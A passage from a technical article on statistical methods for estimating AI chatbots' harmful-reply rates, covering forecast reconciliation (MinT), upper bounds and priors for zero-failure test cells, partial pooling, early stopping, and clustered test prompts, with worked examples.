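The standard method of reconciliation is minimum trace, or MinT, which comes from Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. Its formula is

ỹ = S (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹ SᵀW⁻¹ ŷ

Here ŷ is the column of base estimates and ỹ the column of reconciled ones. W is the covariance matrix of the errors in the base estimates. Its diagonal holds the variance of each error, and its other entries hold the covariances, which are positive for two estimates that tend to be too high together. The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the superscript −1 inverts it. The matrices between the first S and ŷ perform a weighted least-squares fit, which finds the category rates that come closest to all the base estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones.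 The first S then adds these rates up.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are the error variances of the reconciled estimates. MinT minimizes this sum among linear methods that leave coherent estimates unchanged. This condition keeps unbiased base estimates unbiased after reconciliation.

Suppose tests and traffic weights give estimates of 20 harmful replies per 100,000 turns in category A and 10 in category B, while a separate traffic sample gives a total of 45. The errors are independent, with variances of 16, 4 and 25 respectively. The category estimates add up to 30, which is 15 less than the separate estimate of the total.

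When there is only one total and the errors are independent, the formula divides the gap among the estimates in proportion to their variances, which sum to 45 (by coincidence, the same as the estimated total). Category A rises by 15 × 16/45, or 5.3, and category B by 15 × 4/45, or 1.3. The total falls by 15 × 25/45, or 8.3. The reconciled estimates are 25.3, 11.3 and 36.7, which add up apart from rounding. Estimates with larger variances are adjusted more because the gap must come from errors in the three estimates, and those with larger variances have probably contributed more of it.

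Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* that MinT gives each part the best weighted average of its direct estimate and the indirect estimates that the other figures imply. For category A, the direct estimate is 20, with a variance of 16. The indirect estimate is the total minus category B, or 35, with a variance of 25 + 4 = 29. Weighting each estimate by the other's variance gives (29 × 20 + 16 × 35)/45, which is again 25.3.

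If the variances are right, reconciliation reduces the standard error from 4 to 3.2 for category A, from 2 to 1.9 for category B, and from 5 to 3.3 for the total. Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proves that MinT lowers the expected squared error of every estimate under its assumptions, but only on average. If the true rates for A and B were 20 and 10, reconciliation would have improved the total and made both categories worse.

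The size of the gap can also indicate a mistake. Its standard error is √45, or 6.7, so a gap of 15 is about 2.2 standard errors. Unbiased estimates with these variances would differ by at least that much only about one time in 40. Before dividing the gap, the analyst should look for a mistake, such as a test that covers fewer kinds of fraud than the traffic monitor does.

### Bottom-up and top-down as special cases

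Different assumptions about the variances turn the same calculation into other familiar methods.

| Method | Assumed error variances | Category A | Category B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | Total's variance unlimited | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Structural scaling | 1 for each category, 2 for the total | 23.75 | 13.75 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary least squares | All equal | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| MinT | 16, 4 and 25 | 25.3 | 11.3 | 36.7 |
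| Exact total | 16, 4 and 0 | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Proportional top-down | Total's variance 0, categories' in proportion to their rates | 30 | 15 | 45 |

The larger the variance of the estimated total, the more of the gap is closed by adjusting the total rather than the categories. As that variance approaches infinity, the estimated total gets no weight, the category estimates stay the same, and the result is bottom-up aggregation. If the total is exact, only the category estimates change. If their variances are also in the same 2-to-1 ratio as their rates, category A gains 10 and category B gains 5, which gives the same result as splitting the total of 45 according to the forecast shares of two thirds and one third.

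Assuming that variances are proportional to rates is reasonable for counts from a single traffic sample, because the variance of a rare count is about equal to its average. The assumption is less reasonable for test results. The variance of a cell's contribution, wp, is w²p(1 − p)/n, which equals wp times w(1 − p)/n. When failure rates are low, the variances are therefore proportional to the contributions only if the tester assigned prompts to cells in proportion to traffic.

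For analysts with no record of past errors, Nguyen and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares, and Spiliotis and colleagues recommend structural scaling, which assumes that the smallest parts have equal variances and that a total's variance increases with the number of parts in it. Neither method suits misuse rates well, because both would move a category with 0.1 harmful replies per 100,000 turns by as much as one with 100. An evaluator can do better by calculating each estimate's sampling variance from its counts, which also requires no record of past errors.

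For the imaginary chatbot, the tests gave a total of 5.3 with a variance of 8.38, and the traffic sample gave 8 with a variance of about 4. MinT can combine the two estimates if the new model misbehaves about as often as the old one.

| | Base estimate | Variance | Reconciled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English | 4.0 | 7.92 | 5.73 |
| Fraud, Swahili | 1.2 | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Weapons, English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
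| Weapons, Swahili | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Total | 8.0 | 4.00 | 7.13 |

Nearly all of the increase goes to the English fraud cell. The English weapons estimate stays at zero because a cell with no failures has an estimated variance of zero. A more realistic variance of about 0.03 would raise the estimate by less than 0.01. A good estimate of the total therefore barely improves the estimates for rare categories.

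### Categories crossed with languages

Harm categories and languages don't form a single tree, since neither is a subdivision of the other. Wickramasuriya calls data of this kind grouped, as opposed to hierarchical, and the same formula applies. With two categories and two languages, the summing matrix has nine rows. The first five are for the totals:

| | Fraud, English | Fraud, Swahili | Weapons, English | Weapons, Swahili |
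|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swahili | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the other four rows represents one cell and contains a single 1. Unlike iterative proportional fitting, reconciliation allows for errors in the category and language totals, so it still gives an answer when the two sets of totals conflict.

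Reconciling a disagreement about one category can also change the estimates for another. In the final table from the earlier example, the fraud cells are 6 and 3 and the weapons cells are 1 and 2. Suppose every estimate agrees with this table except a separate estimate for fraud, which is 12 instead of 9. If all nine estimates have equal variances and independent errors, reconciliation raises both fraud cells by 0.67 and lowers both weapons cells by 0.33. The weapons cells fall because raising only the fraud cells would push the English, Swahili and overall totals further above their separate estimates.

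A safety team might find it hard to defend lowering its weapons estimate only because of new evidence about fraud. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty in retail, where a shop's forecast for bottled water may change because of unrelated products elsewhere. They suggest presenting each result as a weighted average of direct and indirect estimates, so users can see where it came from.

### Keeping counts at zero or above

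Linear adjustments can also produce impossible results. If the English weapons cell in that example had started at 0.2 instead of 1, with the other estimates still agreeing, it would have ended at −0.13. Rounding does not solve the problem, because rounded estimates may no longer add up. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang, 2023) gives the example of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, where the first two add up to the third, but rounding gives 0, 0 and 1.

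Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, avoid both problems by reconciling probabilities instead of single numbers. The analyst lists every combination of category counts with its probability and its total, then multiplies each probability by the probability that the separate estimate assigns to that total. Dividing the products by their sum gives the reconciled probabilities. The table applies the numbers from their small example to two categories that each produce zero or one harmful reply in a traffic sample.

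| Category A | Category B | Total | Probability from categories | Probability of that total | Product | Reconciled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.250 |

The category estimates alone imply a 50% chance of exactly one harmful reply. The separate estimate of the total gives 20%, and the reconciled figure is 33%. In every outcome, the category counts are non-negative whole numbers that add up to the total. But an outcome that starts with zero probability stays at zero, as in iterative proportional fitting. So an analyst who assumes that a category with no test failures is certain to be safe will still conclude that it is safe, whatever the traffic sample shows. The calculation also assumes that the evidence about the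 total is independent of the evidence about the categories.

Zhang and colleagues instead move probability from incoherent outcomes to coherent ones, in which the category counts add up to the total. Two categories with counts of 0 or 1, and a total from 0 to 2, have 12 possible combinations, of which only four are coherent. They divide the probability of each of the other eight among those four in the way that would have given past forecasts the lowest average Brier score, the squared difference between forecast probabilities and what happened. They argue that fitting the division to past forecasts can correct faults in the base forecasts, such as a false assumption that the categories are independent.

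The method must be trained on past forecasts, and the number of combinations it has to handle grows quickly. Four cells that can each have up to 10 harmful replies give 14,641 coherent combinations, and more than 600,000 combinations when each is paired with every possible total. Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation by moving probability only to the nearest coherent outcomes and by reconciling large structures in steps. Corani and colleagues' method is easier to use for misuse counts because it requires no training.

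### Biased tests

Nobody appears to have published reconciled counts of harmful replies from language models. Forecasters have used reconciliation methods on tourism, retail sales, electricity and crime, where they have long records and can later check their forecasts against the true figures. Whether the methods would work for misuse depends on how well safety data meet the methods' assumptions.

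MinT assumes the base estimates are unbiased. Nguyen and colleagues call this a very strong requirement, because it means nobody could predict the errors from the available data. Errors in safety tests are clearly predictable, because the prompts are deliberately hard and the estimates are therefore likely to be too high.

Suppose the true rates are 10 and 5, for a total of 15, and hard prompts triple the category estimates to 30 and 15. A traffic sample gives the correct total of 15, and the variances are 16, 4 and 25 as before. The gap is now −30, and MinT gives 19.3 and 12.3 for the categories and 31.7 for the total. The category estimates improve, but the total, which was correct, is now more than twice the true figure. Forecast shares would give the correct rates of 10 and 5, because the tests exaggerate both categories by the same factor.

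Because the variances in this example cover only sampling error, the tests get far too much weight. Before reconciling the estimates, an analyst could divide the test-based ones by a factor measuring how much the tests exaggerated an earlier model's failures. This requires traffic data for at least one release, and a test set that exaggerates the new model's failures by a similar factor. The analyst could instead increase the variances of the test-based estimates to allow for the bias, which moves the answer towards the traffic sample.

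Reconciliation can correct only errors that make estimates disagree. If the same grader labels the test responses and the traffic sample, and misses a third of harmful replies in both, every estimate is a third too low. The category estimates may still add up exactly to the overall estimate.

### Too few past releases

Errors in different categories are rarely independent, because the estimates can share a grader, a test method or a traffic sample. If the errors for categories A and B in the first example had a correlation of 0.5, MinT would give 25.7 for A, 12.3 for B and 37.9 for the total. The total is closer to the traffic sample's estimate than it would be with independent errors, because errors in the same direction make the sum of the categories less reliable.

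Forecasters usually estimate these covariances from past errors. A set of m estimates has m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 45 for the nine estimates in the two-by-two example. A grid of five harm categories and ten languages, like the one Vij and colleagues tested, has 66 estimates including totals, and so 2,211 variances and covariances. A developer that had checked its estimates against traffic for six releases would have only 396 past errors to estimate them from. With so few errors, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the developer can't use it in the MinT formula as it stands.

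*Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* calls MinT infeasible in practice without approximations. The usual approximation is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariances towards zero and leaves the variances unchanged. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*, instead break a large structure into small ones, each consisting of a total and its immediate parts. They reconcile these one at a time and repeat until the figures settle, so they never need the full covariance matrix. MinT with shrinkage also held up fairly well in their simulations, but the shortest of these had 15 observations per series, and few developers have released 15 comparable models.

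Treating an estimated W as exact also makes the final intervals too narrow. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, combine past errors with a prior for W and carry the remaining uncertainty into the result. Their intervals widen as the gap between the base estimates grows, whereas MinT's stay the same. In the first example, MinT's 95% interval for the total is about 30 to 43. The method of Carrara and colleagues would give about 28 to 45 if the variances came from five past errors and the weakest prior it allows.

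None of these methods helps if past errors are a poor guide to future ones. MinT assumes that the covariance matrix stays the same from one forecast to the next. But developers change safeguards and graders, and replace test prompts once models handle them well, so the errors for one release may be only weakly related to those for the next. Developers also have more trouble than most forecasters in checking their estimates against the truth. A retailer eventually learns exactly how much it sold, but a developer has only another sample of traffic, labelled by an imperfect grader.

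For now, a developer has to calculate the sampling variances from its counts and use judgement to allow for other errors. In the first example, doubling the standard errors of both categories to allow for unrepresentative prompts changes the reconciled estimates from 25.3, 11.3 and 36.7 to 29.1, 12.3 and 41.4. The developer can report both sets of figures, along with the original estimates and the gap between them.

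## Estimating rates from few or no failures

The imaginary chatbot passed all 200 of its tests on English weapons requests. Under both bottom-up aggregation and reconciliation, that result counted as a failure rate of zero, known with certainty. Results with no failures are common in safety testing, especially when a cell has only a few dozen prompts. An analyst can instead calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be, which depends mainly on the number of tests. Another option is to use a small positive estimate, but its size depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

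### The rule of three

If a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For English weapons, the bound is about 1.5%. With 50 such requests per 100,000 turns, the cell could contribute up to 0.74 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, not zero.

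The rule of three comes from medicine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, or for confidence levels other than 95%, an analyst can use the exact formula. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

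Drug companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. This can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, the upper bound is 14% for a category with 20 clean safety tests and 1.5% for one with 200, but this doesn't suggest that the first category is more dangerous.

Upper bounds also cannot rank models that have no observed failures. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 sampled responses per model typically contain no failures. Two models with that result both have an upper bound of 0.15%, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other.

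### Why the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the observed rate, relies on the normal approximation, which treats the observed rate as following a bell curve around the true rate. When few failures are expected, the real distribution is lopsided, with a large spike at zero. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% will pass all 200 tests in a set 37% of the time, and the interval will then run from zero to zero, missing the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

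*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that this erratic behaviour is more widespread than statisticians had realised, and that common textbook rules for when the interval is safe to use are misleading. For small samples, it recommends either the Wilson interval or an interval based on the Jeffreys prior. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within about two standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p. For no failures in 200 tests, it runs from 0 to 1.9%.

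*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that the normal approximation usually makes error bars far too narrow on small AI evaluations, though it works for benchmarks with thousands of examples. For rare failures, even thousands may not be enough, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of failures. A sample of 200,000 turns with a true rate of 0.5 per 100,000 has one expected failure, the same as 200 tests with a true rate of 0.5%, so the approximation is just as inaccurate.

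*PresenceBench* (2026), an exploratory test of how models adapt to a user's state, reports exact intervals. An exact interval excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. Human raters found 3 safety failures in 90 cases for Claude, which gives an exact interval of 0.7% to 9.4%. The normal approximation gives −0.4% to 7.0%. The raters also found 6 failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 in 72 under another, a sixfold difference that was not statistically significant.

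### Jeffreys smoothing

The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution, a curve over rates from 0 to 1 whose two parameters act like counts of earlier failures and successes. Both parameters are ½, so the prior adds half a failure and half a success to the record. This gives the English weapons category an estimated failure rate of ½ in 201, or 0.25%, and a contribution of 0.12 harmful replies per 100,000 turns.

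Another common choice is the uniform prior, which gives equal weight to all rates and estimates the rate as (K + 1)/(N + 2). For 20 failures in 200 tests, the Jeffreys prior gives 10.2% and the uniform prior gives 10.4%. For no failures in 200 tests, the uniform prior gives 0.50%, twice the Jeffreys estimate. When there are no failures, the upper bound is almost exactly 3/N with the uniform prior. It is about 1.9/N with the Jeffreys prior because that prior gives more weight to rates near zero.

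### Twenty cells without a failure

The choice of prior matters even more when an analyst adds up estimates from many cells. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 turns are harmful requests, divided equally among 20 cells, and the model passes all 100 tests in each cell.

| Method | Share of harmful requests that succeed | Harmful replies per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys smoothing of the pooled tests | 0.025% | 0.25 |
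| Joint 95% upper bound | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| Jeffreys smoothing of each cell | 0.5% | 5 |
| Sum of separate 95% upper bounds | 3% | 30 |

The two smoothed estimates use the same 2,000 clean tests but differ by a factor of 20, entirely because of the prior. Smoothing the pooled tests adds half an imaginary failure in total, while smoothing each of the 20 cells separately adds half a failure per cell, or ten in all.

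Because independent errors average out, 20 separate priors that are each vague about their own cell combine into a strong prior on the overall failure rate. Before any tests, they imply about a 95% chance that this rate is between 34% and 66%. After 2,000 tests with no failures, an analyst who used them would still be about 95% sure that the overall rate was above 0.27%. But if it were that high, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 tests would be less than 1 in 200.

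This also happens with real data. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, gave two small language models prompts meant to make them invent JavaScript packages, and ran each prompt 25 times. The observed rate was 4% for both models. Giving every prompt its own uniform prior raised the estimate to 7%.

Pooling all the tests assumes the opposite, that every cell has the same failure rate. Even if the cells differ, the pooled tests estimate the total correctly here, because each cell has the same share of tests as of traffic. However, they don't show which cells are worse.

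### A joint upper bound

The separate upper bounds add up to 3% because the sum sets every cell to its worst case at once. If all 20 cells had failure rates of 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 tests would be about 1 in 10²⁶. A joint bound instead uses only combinations of rates that are compatible with all the clean results together.

Suppose cell i has traffic weight wᵢ, nᵢ clean tests and an unknown failure rate pᵢ. The expected number of failures in the cell is nᵢpᵢ. The chance of no failures in any cell is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ, which is at most e raised to the power of minus the total expected number of failures. Keeping only the combinations for which the chance is at least 5% therefore requires

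sum over all cells of nᵢ × pᵢ ≤ 3

The overall rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ, which equals the sum of (wᵢ/nᵢ) × nᵢpᵢ. Each expected failure in a cell therefore adds wᵢ/nᵢ to the overall rate. In the worst case, all three expected failures are in the cell where this ratio is largest, so

overall rate ≤ 3 × (largest wᵢ/nᵢ)

In the 20-cell example, each cell has 5% of the harmful requests and 100 tests, so the bound is 3 × 0.05/100, or 0.15%.

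If the four-cell chatbot had passed all 470 of its tests, the joint bound would be 6.0 harmful replies per 100,000 turns. This bound comes from English fraud, which has the largest ratio of requests to tests, with 400 requests per 100,000 turns and 200 tests. The actual tests, which had six failures, gave an estimate of 5.3, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the chatbot was safer than that estimate.

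The bound is much higher when a heavily used language has few tests. If the chatbot served mainly Swahili speakers, with the traffic figures for the two languages swapped, Swahili fraud would have 400 requests per 100,000 turns but only 50 tests. The bound would be 24 per 100,000, and another 1,000 clean tests in English would not lower it. Another 150 clean tests on Swahili fraud would lower it to 7.5, because Swahili weapons would then have the largest ratio of requests to tests. For a fixed number of tests, the bound is lowest when each cell's share of the tests equals its share of the traffic.

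The formula works only when no cell has a failure. If any cell has one, the analyst needs either a numerical search over combinations of rates or a model of how the cells are related.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, which HIP-LLM uses within each domain, is a compromise between treating all cells as identical and treating them as unrelated. In the beta-binomial version, the true failure rates of the cells come from a beta distribution with average μ and strength m, where a larger m means that the cells are more alike. The estimate for a cell with kᵢ failures in nᵢ tests is

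estimated rate = (kᵢ + mμ)/(nᵢ + m)

This is a weighted average of the cell's observed rate and the group average, with weight m/(nᵢ + m) on the group average. It is as if the cell had m extra tests with the group's average result. Estimates for cells with less data move further toward the group average.

Analysts usually estimate μ and m from the cells themselves. Four cells are too few for that, so the following table assumes an average of 2% and a strength of 100.

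| Cell | Failures / tests | Observed rate | Partially pooled rate | Expected squared error compared with observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English | 2/200 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 67% |
| Fraud, Swahili | 3/50 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 33% |
| Weapons, English | 0/200 | 0% | 0.7% | 67% |
| Weapons, Swahili | 1/20 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 17% |

The total rises from 5.3 to 6.4 harmful replies per 100,000 turns. The last column is nᵢ/(nᵢ + m), the factor by which pooling multiplies the expected squared error if μ and m are right. In that case, the 20 Swahili weapons tests are as informative with pooling as 120 would be without it.

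This improvement is an average over cells drawn from the assumed distribution, and pooling can still hide a cell with a very high failure rate. Suppose the model fails on 30% of Swahili weapons requests, and the tests show six failures in 20. Pooling would reduce the estimate to 6.7%. The total would change by less than 0.5 per 100,000 turns because the cell gets so little traffic, but the developer could miss the model's worst weakness. Checking the observed counts would reveal the problem, because if the true rate were 2%, six or more failures in 20 tests would happen only about twice in a million tries.

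An unusual cell also increases the estimated differences between cells, which lowers m and weakens the pooling. With m at 10, the same cell would have an estimate of 21%. But one bad cell among many ordinary ones may not change m much. Developers can reduce the danger by pooling only cells they have reason to think are similar, and by publishing the observed counts beside the pooled rates.

A logistic multilevel model does the same using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It treats each cell's log-odds as a group average plus a deviation, and estimates how large the deviations tend to be. Adding separate terms for harm category and language lets it estimate rates for cells with no tests. If an AI model fails on 1% of fraud requests in English and 6% in Swahili, its odds of failing are about 6.3 times as high in Swahili. Applying the same factor to a 0.5% failure rate for English weapons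 requests gives 3.1% for Swahili ones. This assumes that language has the same effect in every category, which Vij and colleagues' results contradict, since English did worse than the best other language on privacy. A term for each combination of category and language allows for such exceptions, but the analyst needs tests in a cell to estimate its term.

When every cell has zero failures, as in the 20-cell example, the tests provide almost no information about how much failure rates differ between cells. The amount of pooling then depends largely on the prior for those differences, so estimates from partial pooling still depend on assumptions.

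### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluation results. Its first example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. In the model, the number of correct answers in each domain follows a binomial distribution, and the log-odds of success in the two domains come from a shared normal distribution. The software draws thousands of sets of parameter values that are plausible given the data, and the range of these draws shows the uncertainty.

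The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall estimate was about 65%, midway between the two, whereas pooling all the questions would give about 78%. Luettgau and colleagues consider the midpoint more intuitive because the larger domain no longer dominates, but it still depends on the choice to weight the domains equally. For a misuse rate, an analyst would multiply the rates in each draw by the traffic weights and add them up, which also gives an interval for the total.

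Their second example adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks. In it, benchmark averages vary around their domain's average, domain averages around their model's average, and model averages around an overall average. GPT-4o did better than Claude on DS-1000, a data science benchmark, with an interval of 47% to 53% against Claude's 34% to 40%. It also did better on BoolQ, by a smaller margin. Ordinary t-tests showed the same differences.

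In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, going two standard errors either side of the observed rates gives almost the same intervals as HiBayES. Pooling could not improve the estimates much because every benchmark had at least 257 questions. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional standard errors are too narrow because they are narrower than the HiBayES intervals, but one standard error either side of an estimate spans only about half the width of a 95% interval.

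The third example has less data per task. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, usually ten times each at a given setting, for 11,650 attempts in all. On most tasks, a model succeeded every time or failed every time. A plain binomial model did not fit these results well, and a beta-binomial model that gave each task its own success rate fitted them better. In safety tests too, if a model always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest, repeating the prompts reveals little about the failure rate on new ones.

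None of these examples involve rare failures, which would need different priors. In the first example, the prior for the overall average is centred on 50% and puts about 95% probability on values between 12% and 88%. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would be more than nine standard deviations from that centre. The priors also assume that the domains have similar log-odds. Thousands of answers easily outweighed that assumption, but 20 tests per cell might not, and the model could then pull the estimate for a dangerous cell almost all the way to the average.

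### Stopping a test early

Testers can also use multilevel models to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program, also from the UK AI Security Institute, that updates its estimates during a test. It stops testing a group of prompts once the 97% interval for the group's average narrows to a set width, by default 5 percentage points. In nine evaluations with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. On average, the score at the stopping point differed from the score from the full test by 0.6 percentage points.

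Stopping once the interval reaches a fixed width works poorly for rare failures. By the rule of three, about 60 tests with no failures put the upper bound at 5%, so the program could stop while the rate could still be 1% or 0.01%. Pilditch adds a safeguard that multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is very low. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, the program stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

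In that simulation, the safeguard turned on when the estimated rate fell below 10%, but the program's default threshold is now 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it. The program also can't represent a failure rate below 0.25% on any prompt, and that minimum is too high for many harm categories. In another simulation, its 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time, and never when the true rate was exactly zero. For a misuse rate, a developer could instead set a target width for the interval around each cell's contribution, with a narrower target for dangerous categories.

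### Prompts that are not independent

The rule of three treats every test as independent evidence, but test builders often write many versions of the same request. Llewellyn and colleagues used a language model to compare the meanings of prompts in 15 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, looking for clusters of similar prompts. In all 15, the prompts were more clustered than random points would be.

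They then developed a statistical model that groups similar prompts, treats the number of groups as unknown, and gives all prompts in a group the same success rate. They tested it on four sets of attacks against two AI models with 2.8 billion parameters each. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Accounting for the groups reduced the average error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. On one set of attacks, it changed the two models' rates from simple averages of 31% and 21% to 26% and 24%, removing most of the apparent difference.

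The correction gives each group equal weight, so 50 near-copies of one prompt together count as much as a single unusual one. This is more sensible than counting the copies separately, but real users may send some kinds of request far more often than others, so an analyst estimating misuse would still need to weight the groups by real traffic.

A standard correction for clustering divides the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives a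 bound of about 0.8% here.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. In an example Kaur takes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the model gave an unusually harmful response to four of the prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%, but estimating a misuse rate requires the share of responses, which the card does not give. If one unusually harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were unusually harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both exact counts.

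If a human expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last, Kaur counts this as one attempt, not 100. For a second independent attempt, someone has to start again without using what the expert learned.

### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a model's failure rate on a test is p, which would be too high, or half of that, which would be acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

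((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

which is roughly e^(−np/2). With 520 clean tests, the size of the well-known benchmark AdvBench, and even odds to begin with, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7% if p is 1%. If p is 0.1%, it falls only to 44%, and if p is 0.01%, to 49%.

The following table gives the number of clean tests needed to meet each of three standards. The first, which the rule of three is based on, is that a model with this rate would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time.

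| Rate of concern, p | Less than 5% chance of a clean result | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to meet any of these standards at 1% but none of them at 0.1%. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the hundredfold reduction. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result can't halve the odds when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that in that case developers should stop building larger benchmarks for that category and rely on other kinds of evidence.

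Kaur is more positive than many critics about using benchmarks to measure common failures. If p is 1%, 520 clean tests are stronger evidence than a single failure would be. One failure in 520 would still favour the acceptable rate, because about five failures are expected at the higher rate and between two and three at the acceptable one. When p is below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

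The exact numbers depend on comparing a failure rate of p with half that rate. If an acceptable model would almost never fail, about half as many tests would shift the odds by the same amount. Better attacks can reduce the number of tests much further. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed attack reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Finding these percentages for a real attack requires trying it on models known to be safe or unsafe. The result would also show only whether the model is safe or unsafe, not how often ordinary users will get harmful help.

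These limits apply to the failure rate on tests, and a category's contribution to the misuse rate can be far smaller. Only 50 of every 100,000 turns with the imaginary chatbot are English weapons requests, so to show that they contribute less than 0.1 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, its developer needs to show that their failure rate is below 0.2%. This takes about 1,500 tests without a failure. Getting the same bound from ordinary traffic would take 3 million sampled turns without a failure in the category. The 1,500 tests are enough only if the test prompts are at least as likely to cause failures as real requests are. Kaur points out that without some such assumption, a benchmark with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

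## Experiments in which the true rates are known

Developers can rarely check which estimation method came closest to a model's true misuse rate, but researchers have tested such methods on problems where the right answer is known. Forecasters compare their predictions with actual sales or hospital visits. Statisticians simulate data from rates they chose, or hide most of a large evaluation and predict the hidden results from the rest. None of these experiments estimates a misuse rate, but they show how much each method improves accuracy when its assumptions roughly hold, and how well it works with little data.

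### Counts with many zeros

Corani and colleagues tested their reconciliation method, which restricts forecasts to whole numbers of zero or more, on three sets of monthly counts. They added the months up into totals for periods of two months to a year. They compared their method with Gaussian reconciliation, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve and gives the same averages as MinT.

| Data | Number of series | Series with many zeros | Improvement over Gaussian reconciliation |
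|---|---|---|---|
| Car part sales | 219 | 94% | 22% to 51% |
| Syphilis cases in the United States | 53 | 47% | 20% to 42% |
| Hospital patients | 135 | 0% | About 0% |

The ranges cover four measures of accuracy. Each percentage is the improvement divided by the average of the two methods' scores, so it is larger than an ordinary percentage reduction. A figure of 51% means the error fell by about 41%.

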